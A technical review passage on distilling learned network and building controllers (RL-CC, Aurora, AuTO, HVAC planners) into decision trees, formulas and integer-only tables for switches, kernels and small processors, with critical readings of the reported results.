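Fuhrer and colleagues knew of Metis and tried its approach, a single decision tree. They report that a tree small enough for the card's memory "did not perform well", but give no figures. This matters for anyone who wants one tree to be both fast and readable, because the model that worked on the card was a sum of up to ten trees, which is hard to read. Each tree can have 16 leaves, so in principle their outputs can combine in 16¹⁰ ways, about a trillion. With so few inputs the real number must be far smaller, but still too large to list in practice.

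They did want to explain the policy, and they did it without reading the trees. They fed RL-CC nine artificial combinations of past and present conditions and noted the multiplier it returned:

| Previous condition | Now under-used | Now on target | Now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-used | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| On target | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Congested | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Much of this is what an engineer would expect, but the middle column is more surprising. A flow that has just reached its target after a period of under-use cuts its rate by 8%, although it has not yet exceeded the target. Fuhrer and colleagues interpret this as a way to keep the flows from overshooting together, since the others have been speeding up too. RL-CC also responds most strongly when congestion begins and more gently if it persists, whereas DCQCN makes larger cuts as warnings keep arriving.

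Designers of handwritten rules could use this finding. But the method would have worked just as well on the neural network, since it needs only inputs and outputs. Nine points also leave much of the policy unexamined, including its behavior between them.

### Whether RL-CC reached a product

Merritt's *The Data Center’s Traffic Cop*, a post on NVIDIA's blog from before the tree version appeared, described the technology as "coming soon to a data center near you" and said the boosted trees could be adopted immediately.

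There is no public sign that this happened. NVIDIA's *ZTR-RTT Congestion Control Algorithm Overview*, from September 2024, names ZTR-RTT, which also works from round-trip times, as the default for this kind of traffic. *Congestion Control Infrastructure*, from NVIDIA's 2026 documentation, lists two algorithms that customers can switch on, DCQCN and ZTR-RTT. Neither document mentions RL-CC or a learned policy. The public code, NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, consists of the simulator and the training program, with no packaged release.

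Customers can write their own algorithms for some NVIDIA cards, so a customer could be running distilled trees without telling anyone. They could not easily do so on the ConnectX-6 Dx, the card used in the experiments. In the forum thread *Connect X6-DX Programmable congestion control*, NVIDIA's staff say the public programming kit supports BlueField-3 and cards from ConnectX-8 onwards, but not the ConnectX-6 Dx. The 64-server trial shows that a distilled tree can control a real network, but not that any operator chose to depend on one.

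Some of the same researchers have since trained boosted trees directly by reinforcement learning, without a neural network (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2024, *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*). In the version published in 2025, Fuhrer and colleagues report that these trees beat neural networks on problems with structured or categorical inputs and stay competitive on standard control benchmarks. If the same were true in congestion control, trees could be trained directly instead of being distilled from a network.

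### A readable tree for internet traffic

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018) introduced Aurora, a neural network that sets a sender's rate from recent delays and losses. Aurora was partly meant to distinguish packets lost to congestion from those lost for other reasons, such as a phone moving between base stations. The usual internet algorithms can't do this, so they slow down needlessly. In tests by Sharan and colleagues, Aurora took 0.86 milliseconds per decision, which was fast enough for links with a delay of 30 milliseconds. But they objected that such a network needs too much computation to run in the operating system's kernel, where congestion control normally runs, and that nobody can see why it chooses a rate.

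The teacher was trained in the same way as Aurora, and its runs were recorded once to search for a tree that would reproduce its actions. The search splits the recorded data step by step, much as CART does, but its tests can be richer. For example, a test may use the slope of recent delays, not just the latest one. A genetic algorithm looks for good tests by mutating and pruning candidates.

An engineer can follow the resulting tree, unlike RL-CC's boosted trees. The tree first tests whether delay and losses are stable, and if they are, the sender speeds up. If delay has begun to climb, the sender accelerates less. When delay is clearly rising, the tree cuts the rate and sets a flag to 1. While the flag is 1, a separate group of branches manages the recovery, and the tree resets the flag to 0 once conditions are stable again. This one-bit flag serves the same purpose as RL-CC's sliding window.

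Sharan and colleagues also built a larger version. They divided network conditions into four groups, trained a teacher for each, distilled four trees and added a selector that picks a tree by comparing current measurements with past ones. They tested both versions in an emulator on two links. The first had a capacity of 30 Mbps and dropped packets at random (they give the rate as 1% in one place and 2% in another). The second switched its capacity between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds. On that link they measured the average squared gap between the sender's rate and the ideal rate, so lower is better.

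| Controller | Decision time (µs) | Rate on the lossy link (Mbps) | Squared gap on the changing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | under 10 | 1.27 | 126 |
| BBR | under 10 | 25.76 | 124 |
| Aurora | 864 | 27.55 | 53 |
| Aurora with 95% of its weights removed | 703 | 25.97 | 104 |
| One symbolic tree | 23 | 28.40 | 85 |
| Four symbolic trees and a selector | 37 | 28.55 | 44 |

Cubic, a standard internet algorithm, treats every loss as congestion and almost stops sending. Both tree versions beat Aurora on the lossy link. On the changing link, the single tree was clearly worse than its teacher, and only the set of four trees did better. The claim that distillation improved performance everywhere therefore depends on the set of four, which is harder to read than the single tree. The four trees have a similar structure and differ mainly in their thresholds, but a reader would also have to understand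 the selector, which isn't a tree.

Removing 95% of Aurora's weights cut its arithmetic from 1,488 operations to 74 but its decision time by only 19%. Most of the 864 microseconds must therefore have been spent on something other than arithmetic, probably the software that runs the network. A more efficient implementation of the network might have closed much of the gap in decision time without a tree.

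Sharan and colleagues suspect that a copy can beat its teacher because rules suit this problem. To test this, they distilled Aurora into a network half its size and then distilled that network into symbolic rules. Average return fell from 832 to 641 in the first step and rose to 687 in the second. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is one set of three numbers, and the final policy was still 17% below Aurora.

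The largest gap in the evidence is whether the trees share a link fairly among flows. Fuhrer and colleagues point out that Aurora's design covers only a single flow. Sharan and colleagues leave fairness to future work, so they have shown only that their trees can fill a link.

### Formulas, rules and slower networks

Engineers can also distill learned controllers into compact formulas instead of trees. In *Closed-Form Congestion Control via Deep Symbolic Regression*, Martins, Almeida and colleagues at Ericsson (2024) did this for a controller of the links between 5G antennas and their processing units, allowing up to 32 symbols per formula. When they recorded the learned controller, they replaced half of its actions with random ones, which pushed the simulated network into the long delays and losses that a good controller avoids. This addresses the same problem as DAgger but needs only one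 round of recording.

They fitted the formulas to recordings with one or two senders and tested the best one with up to 40. As senders were added, its delay and link use worsened more slowly than the teacher's. The study was a simulation in which no packets were lost during evaluation, so it provides little evidence about heavy congestion. The formula also shows that a controller can be easy to compute and still hard to interpret. It takes the cosine of an expression in which the round-trip time appears four times, and it does not use packet loss at all. Few people could tell from reading it when the sender will slow down.

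Congestion-control rules could be hard to interpret even before neural networks were involved. Winstein and Balakrishnan, in *TCP ex Machina*, presented Remy, a program that generates congestion control algorithms from a description of the network and a goal. Balakrishnan (2013) explains in a mailing-list post, *TCP ex Machina*, that Remy produces a set of rules matching three measured signals to an action. Remy has no teacher network to imitate, and every rule can be read. Yet Pendleton (2013), in *tcp ex machina*, quotes a passage in which Remy's designers admit that they don't clearly understand why its algorithms work, and that finding the purpose of dozens of rules requires reverse engineering.

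Newer work uses language models to produce readable rules. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a language model controls a sender directly, and GPT-5 then summarises its logged decisions as an algorithm. The summary closely matched the logged behaviour. In it, the sender raises its rate only when no packets need resending, the round-trip time is stable and throughput isn't falling. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) has a language model write the congestion control code instead of controlling the sender.

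Engineers can also keep the neural network and run it less often. In the talk *RDMA*, two Intel engineers, Kashyap and Yu (2025), accept that running a neural network for every packet takes too much computation. They propose that an ordinary algorithm handle each acknowledgement while the neural network occasionally adjusts the amount of data in flight. This removes the need for a faster tree, at least where a classic algorithm can cope between adjustments.

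*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) uses threshold rules to guard Sage, a neural sender trained on recordings of many existing algorithms. The method searches for network conditions in which Sage performs badly and learns rules that adjust Sage's action when, for example, loss is high or delay has risen sharply. It then repeats the search against the protected controller, adds the new failures to the data and relearns all the rules. The loop resembles DAgger, but the rules need to cover only the risky states, and Sage makes the remaining decisions.

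## Running tree controllers on switches, in kernels and on small processors

RL-CC's neural network was too slow for a network card with a few hundred bytes of memory and no floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for a computer to handle fractions. Switches, operating-system kernels and cheap processors have similar limits. All of these limits affect a neural network, because each layer multiplies its inputs by fractional weights and adds up the results. A decision tree only compares numbers, which these devices can do quickly.

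### What a switch can compute

A switch forwards packets between the cables plugged into it, and a programmable switch lets its owner decide what happens to each packet. In *Leo*, Jafri, Rao and colleagues describe the hardware as a fixed line of stages, sometimes only about ten. Each stage looks up some of the packet's fields in a match-action table and carries out the action listed in the matching entry, such as choosing an exit port. P4, the usual programming language for these switches, has no floating-point operations or loops (*pForest*, 2019). The stages can add, subtract and compare whole numbers but generally cannot multiply them.

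In exchange, a packet passes through the stages in a few hundred nanoseconds, whereas a round trip to the switch's general-purpose processor takes hundreds of microseconds. Most packets could not go to the processor anyway, because the link to it carries tens of gigabits per second, while the stages handle terabits per second.

The tables use two kinds of memory. SRAM matches only exact values. TCAM also matches patterns with wildcards, but it costs more and uses more power. For example, the pattern `01**` matches every four-bit number that begins with 01 (4, 5, 6 and 7).

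### From a tree to table entries

Suppose a switch has to give each flow a priority. It knows how much the flow has already sent and how long the queue is, both as four-bit numbers from 0 to 15. An invented tree for the job has three tests and four leaves:

- If the flow has sent less than 4 and the queue is shorter than 8, give it high priority.
- If it has sent less than 4 and the queue is 8 or longer, give it medium priority.
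- If it has sent at least 4 but less than 12, give it medium priority.
- If it has sent 12 or more, give it low priority.

IIsy, an early system for putting trees on switches, would convert this tree in four steps:

1. List the thresholds for each input. The tree tests the amount sent at 4 and 12, and the queue at 8.
2. Number the ranges between the thresholds. For the amount sent, 0–3 becomes code 0, 4–11 becomes code 1 and 12–15 becomes code 2. For the queue, 0–7 becomes code 0 and 8–15 becomes code 1.
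3. Build a table for each input that turns its value into a code.
4. Build a final table that turns each combination of codes into an action.

The result is ten entries:

| Table | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sent | `00**` | code 0 |
| Amount sent | `01**` | code 1 |
| Amount sent | `10**` | code 1 |
| Amount sent | `11**` | code 2 |
| Queue length | `0***` | code 0 |
| Queue length | `1***` | code 1 |
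| Priority | sent 0, queue 0 | high |
| Priority | sent 0, queue 1 | medium |
| Priority | sent 1, any queue | medium |
| Priority | sent 2, any queue | low |

A flow that has sent 9 units (1001 in binary) matches `10**` and gets code 1, so its priority is medium regardless of the queue. The two input tables can share one stage, and the final table needs a second stage. Without wildcards, the same tree would need 38 entries: 16 for each input and six for the combinations.

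The thresholds 4, 8 and 12 are unusually easy to express as binary patterns. The four-bit range from 1 to 14 takes six patterns: `0001`, `001*`, `01**`, `10**`, `110*` and `1110`. In the worst case, a range of w-bit values takes 2w − 2 patterns, which is 30 for a 16-bit input. A programmer can sometimes use fewer entries because TCAM gives earlier entries precedence. For example, an entry for 0, an entry for 15 and a catch-all after them are enough to separate 0, 1 to 14, and 15.

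### When the tables outgrow the switch

The final table is a bigger problem than the ranges because it may need an entry for every combination of the inputs' codes. A complete tree of depth six has 63 tests. If these are spread evenly over nine inputs, each input has seven thresholds and eight codes, and the final table has up to 8⁹ combinations, about 134 million. Jafri and colleagues calculate that IIsy would need more than 100 million SRAM entries for such a tree. *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (2025) gives a figure of over 3 × 10¹¹ TCAM entries for a tree that classifies handwritten digits from ten inputs. *An Efficient Design of Intelligent Network Data Plane*, which presents the NetBeacon system, also treats the rapid growth in table entries as a main obstacle to running trees on switches.

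All of these come from designers of competing systems. The figure of 100 million entries is a worst case, for a switch that must have room for any tree of that depth, and a particular tree may need far fewer.

Other designs follow the tree down one level per stage. This keeps the tables small, but the number of stages limits the tree's depth. The system in *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* writes the route into the packet, adding a 0 for each left turn and a 1 for each right turn. The next table uses this route to identify the branch the packet has reached.

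Leo evaluates two levels of a tree at a time. A packet follows only one path, so the next two levels involve only three tests, the current one and the two below it. The switch runs all three at once and uses a small table to pick the outcome. A tree of depth D then needs about D/2 + 1 stages instead of D + 1. On Intel's Tofino switches, Leo could fit any tree of depth ten into SRAM, while earlier designs stopped at depth five. With TCAM it reached depth 22, as long as the tree had no more than 1,024 leaves.

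Reports conflict about what runs on real switches. *pForest* describes a prototype on existing hardware, but Jafri and colleagues write that pForest has run only on software switches. They also found that the public code of SwitchTree, an extension of pForest, did not compile for Tofino.

### Most trees on switches classify traffic

Leo, NetBeacon and the others sort packets into types. *DeviceRadar* (2024) identifies household and industrial devices by their traffic. Akem and Zilberman detect intrusions in networks of medical devices with a model that runs entirely on a network card. The designers train these models on labelled records.

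Classifier trees and controller trees can both be converted to table entries, because the hardware handles a leaf that names a priority just like a leaf that names an attack. Accuracy figures for classifiers don't apply to controllers, because a controller's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change the conditions for its next decision.

In another approach to reinforcement learning on switches, the device itself learns, without a teacher network. *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Path Selection for Programmable Networks* (Zerna Torres, Avgeris and colleagues, 2025) reviews several examples. QCMP balances load with a table of Q values, one for each combination of state and action, but such tables grow quickly as states are added. *Revisiting the Classics* (Simpson and Pezaros, 2022) presents OPaL, which was built for network cards and also uses classical methods instead of a neural network.

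Zerna Torres and colleagues store even less, just a probability for each available path. After a packet has used a path with probability P, the switch works out a reward R between 0 and 1 from the queue length and the delay. It then raises P by

α × R × (1 − P).

If α is 0.5, P is 0.5 and R is 0.8, the path's new probability is 0.7. The reward formula includes a curve that P4 can't calculate, so the researchers computed its values in advance and stored them in a match-action table. In an emulated network with two paths, the controller moved traffic to the other path as congestion built up. Unlike a tree that stays fixed after distillation, it can keep adjusting to new conditions. But it learns only which path has performed well recently, and can't represent a rule such as "use the second path for large flows when the first is busy".

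### AuTO and its tree

AuTO, a traffic scheduler for datacentres, is the clearest case besides RL-CC of a distilled controller on network hardware. It has two neural networks. The first takes 143 inputs describing long flows and assigns each running long flow a priority, a maximum rate and a path. The second takes 700 inputs describing finished short flows and sets the thresholds of a queueing system that handles short flows without a separate decision for each one.

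AuTO divides the work this way because its network takes 62 milliseconds on average to decide about a flow, and a short flow is over by then. Meng, Wang and colleagues used Metis to distill each network into a tree with up to 2,000 leaves, ten times as many as they allowed for Pensieve. The tree for long flows chose the same action as the original network 93.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the Pensieve tree, which chooses bitrates. The researchers suggest that flow scheduling has a simpler underlying logic than choosing bitrates.

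In tests on 16 servers connected by one switch, with recorded web-search and data-mining traffic, the trees performed within 2% of the original AuTO scheduler, which had outperformed earlier schedulers by up to 48%. The trees made decisions 26.8 times faster, in about 2.3 milliseconds instead of 62. On the data-mining traffic, this speed allowed individual decisions for 33% more flows, which carried 46% more bytes.

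Meng, Wang and colleagues then let the tree schedule medium-sized flows, which AuTO had been too slow to handle individually. Average flow completion time improved by 1.5% on the web-search traffic and 4.4% on the data-mining traffic, and by up to 8% for the medium-sized flows, even though the tree's training had included no such flows. The tree outperformed AuTO because it was fast enough to schedule these flows individually, so the 2% loss from copying is an incomplete measure of its performance.

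An optimised version of the neural network might have achieved some of the same gain, but Metis's tests did not include one. AuTO's networks, like Pensieve's, have fewer than ten hidden layers, and 62 milliseconds is a long time for so little arithmetic. The tree can't have spent most of its 2.3 milliseconds on threshold tests either, because a balanced tree with 2,000 leaves needs only about 11 of them to reach an answer. The surrounding software probably took up most of the time in both cases.

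When the researchers moved the tree for long flows to a Netronome NFP-4000, a programmable network card, the average decision time fell to 9.37 microseconds. The program was about 1,000 lines long, but a tree with 2,000 leaves has 1,999 tests, so either the program stored its tests as data or the card ran a smaller tree. The published account doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

They expected a programmable switch to be faster still, but left that to future work. The full tree would exceed the limits that Jafri and colleagues later reported for Leo, which are 1,024 leaves at the greatest depth and ten inputs when it handles two levels at a time. To fit AuTO on such a switch, an engineer would have to cut the leaves by about half and the inputs from 143 to ten. Pruning may remove enough leaves without much harm, since agreement with the teacher varied by less than 10% over a wide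 range of tree sizes in Metis's tests. Removing 133 inputs is a much bigger change, and there is no evidence on how AuTO would perform without them.

### Whole-number tests in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and on most computers it handles every packet. Controllers are easier to write as ordinary programs outside the kernel, but then the kernel has to interrupt its work to get each decision from them. *LiteFlow* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect with Aurora, the neural congestion controller. When the kernel queried Aurora every 100 milliseconds instead of every millisecond, the average goodput of a single flow fell from 672 to 585 Mbps, because Aurora reacted too late to congestion. But with ten flows, querying it every millisecond limited total throughput to 5.5 Gbps, compared with 16.1 Gbps for BBR, which runs inside the kernel. Handling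 the interruptions took up 72% of the processor's working time.

Code inside the kernel has to meet strict conditions. Linux offers a mechanism called eBPF for loading small programs into a running kernel, which checks each program before compiling it to machine code. According to *When eBPF Meets Machine Learning* (2024), these programs can't use floating-point arithmetic, have little working memory and can't request more while they run. The invented switch tree meets all of these conditions when it is written as nested tests:

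```
if (sent < 4) {
    if (queue < 8) return HIGH;
    return MEDIUM;
}
if (sent < 12) return MEDIUM;
return LOW;
```

The program needs no working memory beyond its two inputs and always finishes within two tests, so its running time is predictable.

Fractional thresholds are easy to remove from a tree. If a tree tests whether a delay is below 2.5 milliseconds and the kernel measures delay in whole microseconds, the test becomes "below 2,500", which gives the same answer because both sides are multiplied by 1,000. If the input is a whole number, "below 4.5" can be replaced with "below 5". Rounding causes more error in a neural network, where the error from one layer feeds into the next.

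Some hardware allows only one kind of comparison, and converting a tree's other tests to that form can introduce off-by-one errors. Leo's tests all have the form "less than". To convert "greater than 4", an engineer should write "less than 5" and swap the two branches. As written, Jafri and colleagues' recipe swaps the branches but keeps the 4, which would send a value of exactly 4 down the wrong branch.

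The published eBPF trees are classifiers too. *A flow-based IDS using Machine Learning in eBPF* (2021) uses a tree to decide whether each packet is malicious, taking into account earlier packets in the same flow. *When eBPF Meets Machine Learning* uses one to infer what type of data a piece of kernel memory holds. The designers chose a single tree over boosted trees because a sum of many trees is harder to fit within eBPF's limits. Fuhrer and colleagues chose boosted trees over a single tree for RL-CC.

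The same two forms, nested tests or a table of thresholds, also work in the code of factory controllers and on microcontrollers, the cheap chips in appliances and sensors. Many microcontrollers lack floating-point circuits. *InTreeger* (2025) is a framework for running trees on them using only integers.

### Shrinking the neural network instead

An engineer can also keep the neural network and quantise it, rounding its weights to integers with few bits. Work combining quantisation with distillation is as old as most of the work on trees. *Low Precision Policy Distillation with Application to Low-Power, Real-time Sensation-Cognition-Action Loop* (2018) trained a full-precision teacher and distilled it into a low-precision network for energy-saving chips.

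LiteFlow runs quantised neural networks in the Linux kernel. If a congestion controller outputs a fraction of the link's capacity, rounding that output to an integer would leave only 0 or 1, and the sender would either stop or use the whole link. LiteFlow first multiplies the output by a large number. Multiplying by 1,000, for example, allows 1,001 possible rates. LiteFlow also replaces functions that the kernel lacks with lookup tables and translates the network into C, layer by layer. Accuracy fell by 2% on average. LiteFlow raised goodput by up to 44.4% compared with running the same networks outside the kernel.

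Zhang and colleagues also object that a Metis tree, like any other frozen copy, can't adapt when traffic changes, and they report that this reduces performance by more than 30%. They measured this on a quantised version of Aurora that they kept fixed while changing the background traffic every 20 minutes, so the result shows the danger of freezing any policy, whether or not it is a tree. LiteFlow instead keeps training a full network outside the kernel and installs a new quantised copy when the network and the installed copy have diverged. It prepares the new copy while the old one is still working, then switches to it in a few nanoseconds.

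The same arrangement could supply new trees. Metis takes less than 40 seconds to convert a trained network, and Leo already keeps two trees on the switch so it can fill one while the other handles traffic. An operator would still have to check each new tree before it took over, and a tree that changes every few minutes would lose much of the benefit of being readable.

RL-CC provides the most direct measured comparison of neural networks and trees. On the same card, Fuhrer and colleagues cut the time per decision to about 450 microseconds with a quantised network and to 0.9 microseconds with boosted trees, although part of that gain came from removing the network's memory. The result depends heavily on the hardware, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can rewire, suit neural networks much better. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026)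 reports that Kresse and Lampert quantised controllers for simulated robots to two or three bits per weight with negligible loss. On a small FPGA, their networks chose each action within microseconds, using microjoules of energy.

Trees suit FPGAs too. *FQTree* (2026) compiles boosted trees into circuits of comparisons and selectors, without the multiplications and additions that dominate a neural network's computation. Neural networks are more established in FPGA control, though. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) sorts earlier FPGA controllers trained by reinforcement learning into two main classes, lookup tables and neural networks. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) instead trains a policy directly as a logic circuit.

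If a quantised network can already decide within microseconds, speed is a weak reason to replace it with a tree. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* suggests distilling controllers for particle accelerators into student models chosen for readability instead of size. It proposes, for example, a simple map from beam measurements to magnet settings, which operators could compare directly with the correction table they already use.

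## Tree controllers for heating and cooling buildings

A heating controller often makes just one decision every fifteen minutes, so almost any neural network is fast enough. The case for a tree is instead that an engineer can check every path through it before it controls a real room, and that building staff can take over a set of threshold rules more easily than a neural network. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, add the commercial reason that energy companies are responsible for what their products do and customers may ask for an explanation.

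### Setpoints, comfort and energy

The controller usually picks a target temperature, called a setpoint, and leaves simpler equipment to reach it. A room often has two setpoints. The heating comes on if the temperature falls below the lower one, and the cooling comes on if it rises above the higher one. According to *From Data to Valves* (2026), a proportional-integral loop commonly drives the valves in air-conditioning systems. It adjusts a valve based on the current gap between target and measurement and the gap accumulated over time. Technicians tune this loop once, when they commission the building.

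Choosing setpoints well is difficult because buildings respond slowly. Walls and floors store heat, so a decision made now can still affect the room hours later. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) gives the example of a room half a degree too warm while the weather is cooling it quickly. If the controller drops the setpoint to its minimum for the next fifteen minutes, the room may end up too cold.

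They worked with a simulated building of 463 square metres and used this reward:

reward = −w × energy use − (1 − w) × degrees outside the comfort range.

The winter comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C. The formula estimates energy use from how far the setpoints are from their "off" positions. When people are in the building, the energy weight w is 0.01, so the penalty is 0.99 points for each degree outside the comfort range and 0.01 points for each degree of setpoint distance. When the building is empty, w is 1 and comfort doesn't count.

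### A teacher that gives different answers

An and colleagues' teacher chooses setpoints by search rather than with a network that outputs an action. A neural network trained on the building's records predicts the room temperature fifteen minutes ahead from the current temperature, the weather, the number of people and the setpoints. The search generates 1,000 random sequences of setpoints, each 20 steps (five hours) long, and uses these predictions to pick the one with the highest predicted reward. The controller applies only the first step of that sequence and searches again fifteen minutes later.

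The heating setpoint can be any whole number from 15 to 23 °C and the cooling setpoint any whole number from 21 to 30 °C, which gives up to 90 pairs per step and about 10³⁹ possible sequences. A thousand random sequences cover almost none of these. The best of the thousand may start with a poor setpoint and rank first because its later steps happened to be good.

An and colleagues ran this kind of controller ten times on the same simulated day with the same weather. At one moment, it had a more than 10% chance of choosing each of two very different heating setpoints, 15 °C and 22 °C. Some of this variation is harmless, because any heating setpoint below the room's temperature leaves the heating off. But in a room at 21 °C, the 22 °C setpoint would turn the heating on, while the 15 °C setpoint would leave it off.

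To distill the controller, An and colleagues ran the search repeatedly for each state and recorded the most frequent setpoint. They then used CART to fit a tree to these pairs of states and setpoints. They sampled the states from the building's own records and added random noise scaled to 1% of each variable's spread, because covering every combination of inputs would have taken too long. With only 20 values for each of five continuous inputs, there are 3.2 million combinations, which would take 444 hours to compute at half a second each.

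This is one round of copying, without the DAgger loop. The records contain the states the building's earlier controller reached, and the noise is too small to take the sample far beyond them.

### Checking and repairing a path

An and colleagues wanted the tree to meet three criteria:

1. If the room is comfortable, it should stay comfortable with at least a probability that the building manager chooses.
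2. If the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the room's temperature.
3. If the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the room's temperature.

The second and third criteria specify only the direction of the correction, because the right amount depends on the weather and on how fast the temperature is changing. These are also the two criteria that an engineer can check exactly, because every path through a tree limits each input to an interval, and the leaf at the end gives the same setpoint for all inputs within those intervals.

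Take an invented tree for a building that accepts heating setpoints of up to 26 °C. One of its paths looks like this:

| Test on the path | Answer | Room temperatures still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 5 °C or colder outside? | Yes | any |
| Is the room at 22 °C or below? | No | above 22 °C |
| Are there ten people or fewer? | Yes | above 22 °C |
| Is the room at 24 °C or below? | No | above 24 °C |
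| Leaf: heat to 25 °C | | above 24 °C |

Every temperature that reaches this leaf is above the comfort limit of 23.5 °C, so the second criterion applies. The setpoint has to be below every temperature in the interval, so it can't be higher than 24 °C. The leaf's setpoint is 25 °C, so a room at 24.5 °C would get more heat when it is already too warm.

An and colleagues repair such a leaf by changing its setpoint to the middle of the comfort range, which here is 21.75 °C, or 22 °C if the equipment accepts only whole numbers. The heating now stays off on this path, and no other leaf changes. The check needs no simulation and covers outdoor temperatures that never occurred in the records. Researchers can also check some neural networks directly, but checking a tree only requires comparing intervals.

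The method has a gap when a leaf's interval crosses the comfort limit. Suppose the invented path lacked its last test, so that the leaf handled every room above 22 °C. The printed algorithm checks only leaves whose whole interval lies outside the comfort range, so it would skip this one, even though a room at 24.5 °C would still get more heat. The explanation of the algorithm suggests that the check covers any leaf that handles such a room, and the claimed 100% guarantee requires this. An engineer could close the gap by splitting the leaf at the 23.5 °C limit and editing only the warmer half.

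An and colleagues fitted one tree for Pittsburgh's climate and one for Tucson's. The Pittsburgh tree had 599 leaves and passed both exact criteria without editing. The Tucson tree had 1,646 leaves, and 88 of them, about 5%, failed the criterion for cold rooms and needed editing. The paper doesn't explain why they failed, but the reward ignores comfort in an empty building, so some of these leaves may copy decisions to let an empty room go cold.

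No leaf in either city failed the criterion for warm rooms. The heating setpoints could not have failed it, because they go no higher than 23 °C, half a degree below the upper comfort limit.

### What the 95% figure means

For the first criterion, An and colleagues sampled comfortable states, applied the tree's setpoint and used the neural network to predict the next temperature. The predicted temperature stayed comfortable in 94.6% of cases in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson.

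These figures cover a single fifteen-minute step. If the steps were independent, a 94.6% chance of avoiding a violation in each step would give an 80% chance of avoiding one for an hour. Real steps aren't independent, and many of the violations may be tiny, but the figure is weak evidence of performance over a whole day.

Checking one step is not equivalent in general to checking any number of steps, although An and colleagues offer a proof that it is. Suppose a room at 20.6 °C loses 0.4 degrees per step. After one step it is at 20.2 °C and passes, but after two it is at 19.8 °C and fails. The proof assigns this failure to the state at 20.2 °C, so the room at 20.6 °C is still marked as safe. The two checks disagree whenever a state passes its first step but fails at a later one. Both checks also depend on the neural network's predictions, so an error in the network can hide a fault in the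 tree.

### Whether the tree beat its teacher

The trees then controlled the simulated building throughout January. Compared with the building's default rules, they saved 149.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson. CLUE, an earlier controller that plans in a similar way and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, saved 129.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 32.5 kWh in Tucson.

An and colleagues report that the tree increased energy savings by 68.4% and comfort by 14.8% on average. The energy figure is roughly the average of a 15% improvement in Pittsburgh and a 121% improvement in Tucson, where the savings were small to begin with. Across both cities combined, the tree saved 37% more energy than CLUE, a difference of about 59 kWh in a month.

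A tree can plausibly outperform this kind of teacher. If the search picks the best setpoint in 40% of its runs and spreads the rest across many others, the teacher is wrong more often than not, but a tree that copies its most frequent choice is always right. An and colleagues give this explanation, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of taking the most frequent choice from the effect of using a tree. They didn't test a controller that repeats the search during operation and uses the most frequent choice directly. Repeating the search for one state took 16.8 seconds on average, so such a controller could easily finish within fifteen minutes, and it might save just as much. Their main comparison is also with CLUE, which uses a different search from the tree's teacher.

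The tree took 0.19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 213 for the conventional planning controller and 326 for CLUE. This speedup of more than a thousandfold makes little difference when decisions are fifteen minutes apart. It would matter only if the building's computer were much weaker than the desktop with a graphics card that An and colleagues used.

Performance stopped improving after about 100 training pairs, but the trees kept growing as more were added. A tree fitted to 100 pairs can't have more than 100 leaves, so the trees with 599 and 1,646 leaves were much larger than they needed to be. This matters to the building staff who would have to maintain them.

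### Trees that gradient descent can train

Another group of researchers starts with a small tree and trains it much like a neural network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small adjustments, each of which must have a small effect on the output. An ordinary threshold doesn't allow this, because moving it slightly either changes nothing or sends a state down a different branch.

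A differentiable decision tree softens each test. It sends a state left with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·x − φ)),

where x is the list of inputs, β gives each input a weight and φ acts as the threshold. If the price of electricity is the only input with a weight, β is 10 and φ is 5, then a price of 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) goes left with a probability of 73% and a price of 0.9 with 98%. The output is a mixture of all the leaves. After training, the researchers keep only the input with the largest weight in each test and turn it back into an ordinary threshold. The tree that runs is therefore slightly different from the one they trained, and it can lose performance if two inputs had similar weights.

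*Distill2Explain* (Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2024) used this method to distill a controller for a home battery. The problem is similar to controlling heating, since the controller also has to decide when to use or store energy as prices change. The teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. Every hour, it chose among five charging and discharging levels based on the price, the battery's charge, and the household's demand and solar output.

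The distilled trees were two or three tests deep, so they had only four or eight leaves. In simulations with recorded data from a Belgian household, they performed about 5% worse than the DQN and 20 to 25% better than a rule that uses as much of the home's own solar power as possible. With a simple day-and-night tariff, two of the five training runs at each depth did noticeably worse than the others.

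One of the trees charges the battery only when solar output is high and demand is low, which a homeowner could understand immediately. In a simplified version of the problem, the DQN sometimes discharged the battery when electricity was cheap, a choice that Gokhale and colleagues say even experts would struggle to understand. They leave a trial with real users to future work.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues applied the idea to a heat pump in BOPTEST, a simulator for comparing building controllers. They blamed the unstable training on adjusting all the tests at once, because a small change near the top of a tree can disrupt everything below it. Their method trains the top test first and holds it fixed, then repeatedly expands the leaf that differs most from the teacher. The tree can therefore grow deep where the teacher's policy is complicated and stay shallow elsewhere.

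One paper distilled trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests from a deep Q-network (DQN) and ran them for 14 simulated days. With enough tests, trees with branches of uneven length came closer to the DQN's reward than full trees of the same size. The paper plots this difference but doesn't state its size, and it doesn't compare the trees with a rule-based controller. Daikin, which makes heat pumps, funded the work.

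A tree can also serve just to interpret a controller. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) uses trees to represent PPO agents' decisions to charge a building's battery, discharge it or leave it idle.

### Trees trained without a teacher

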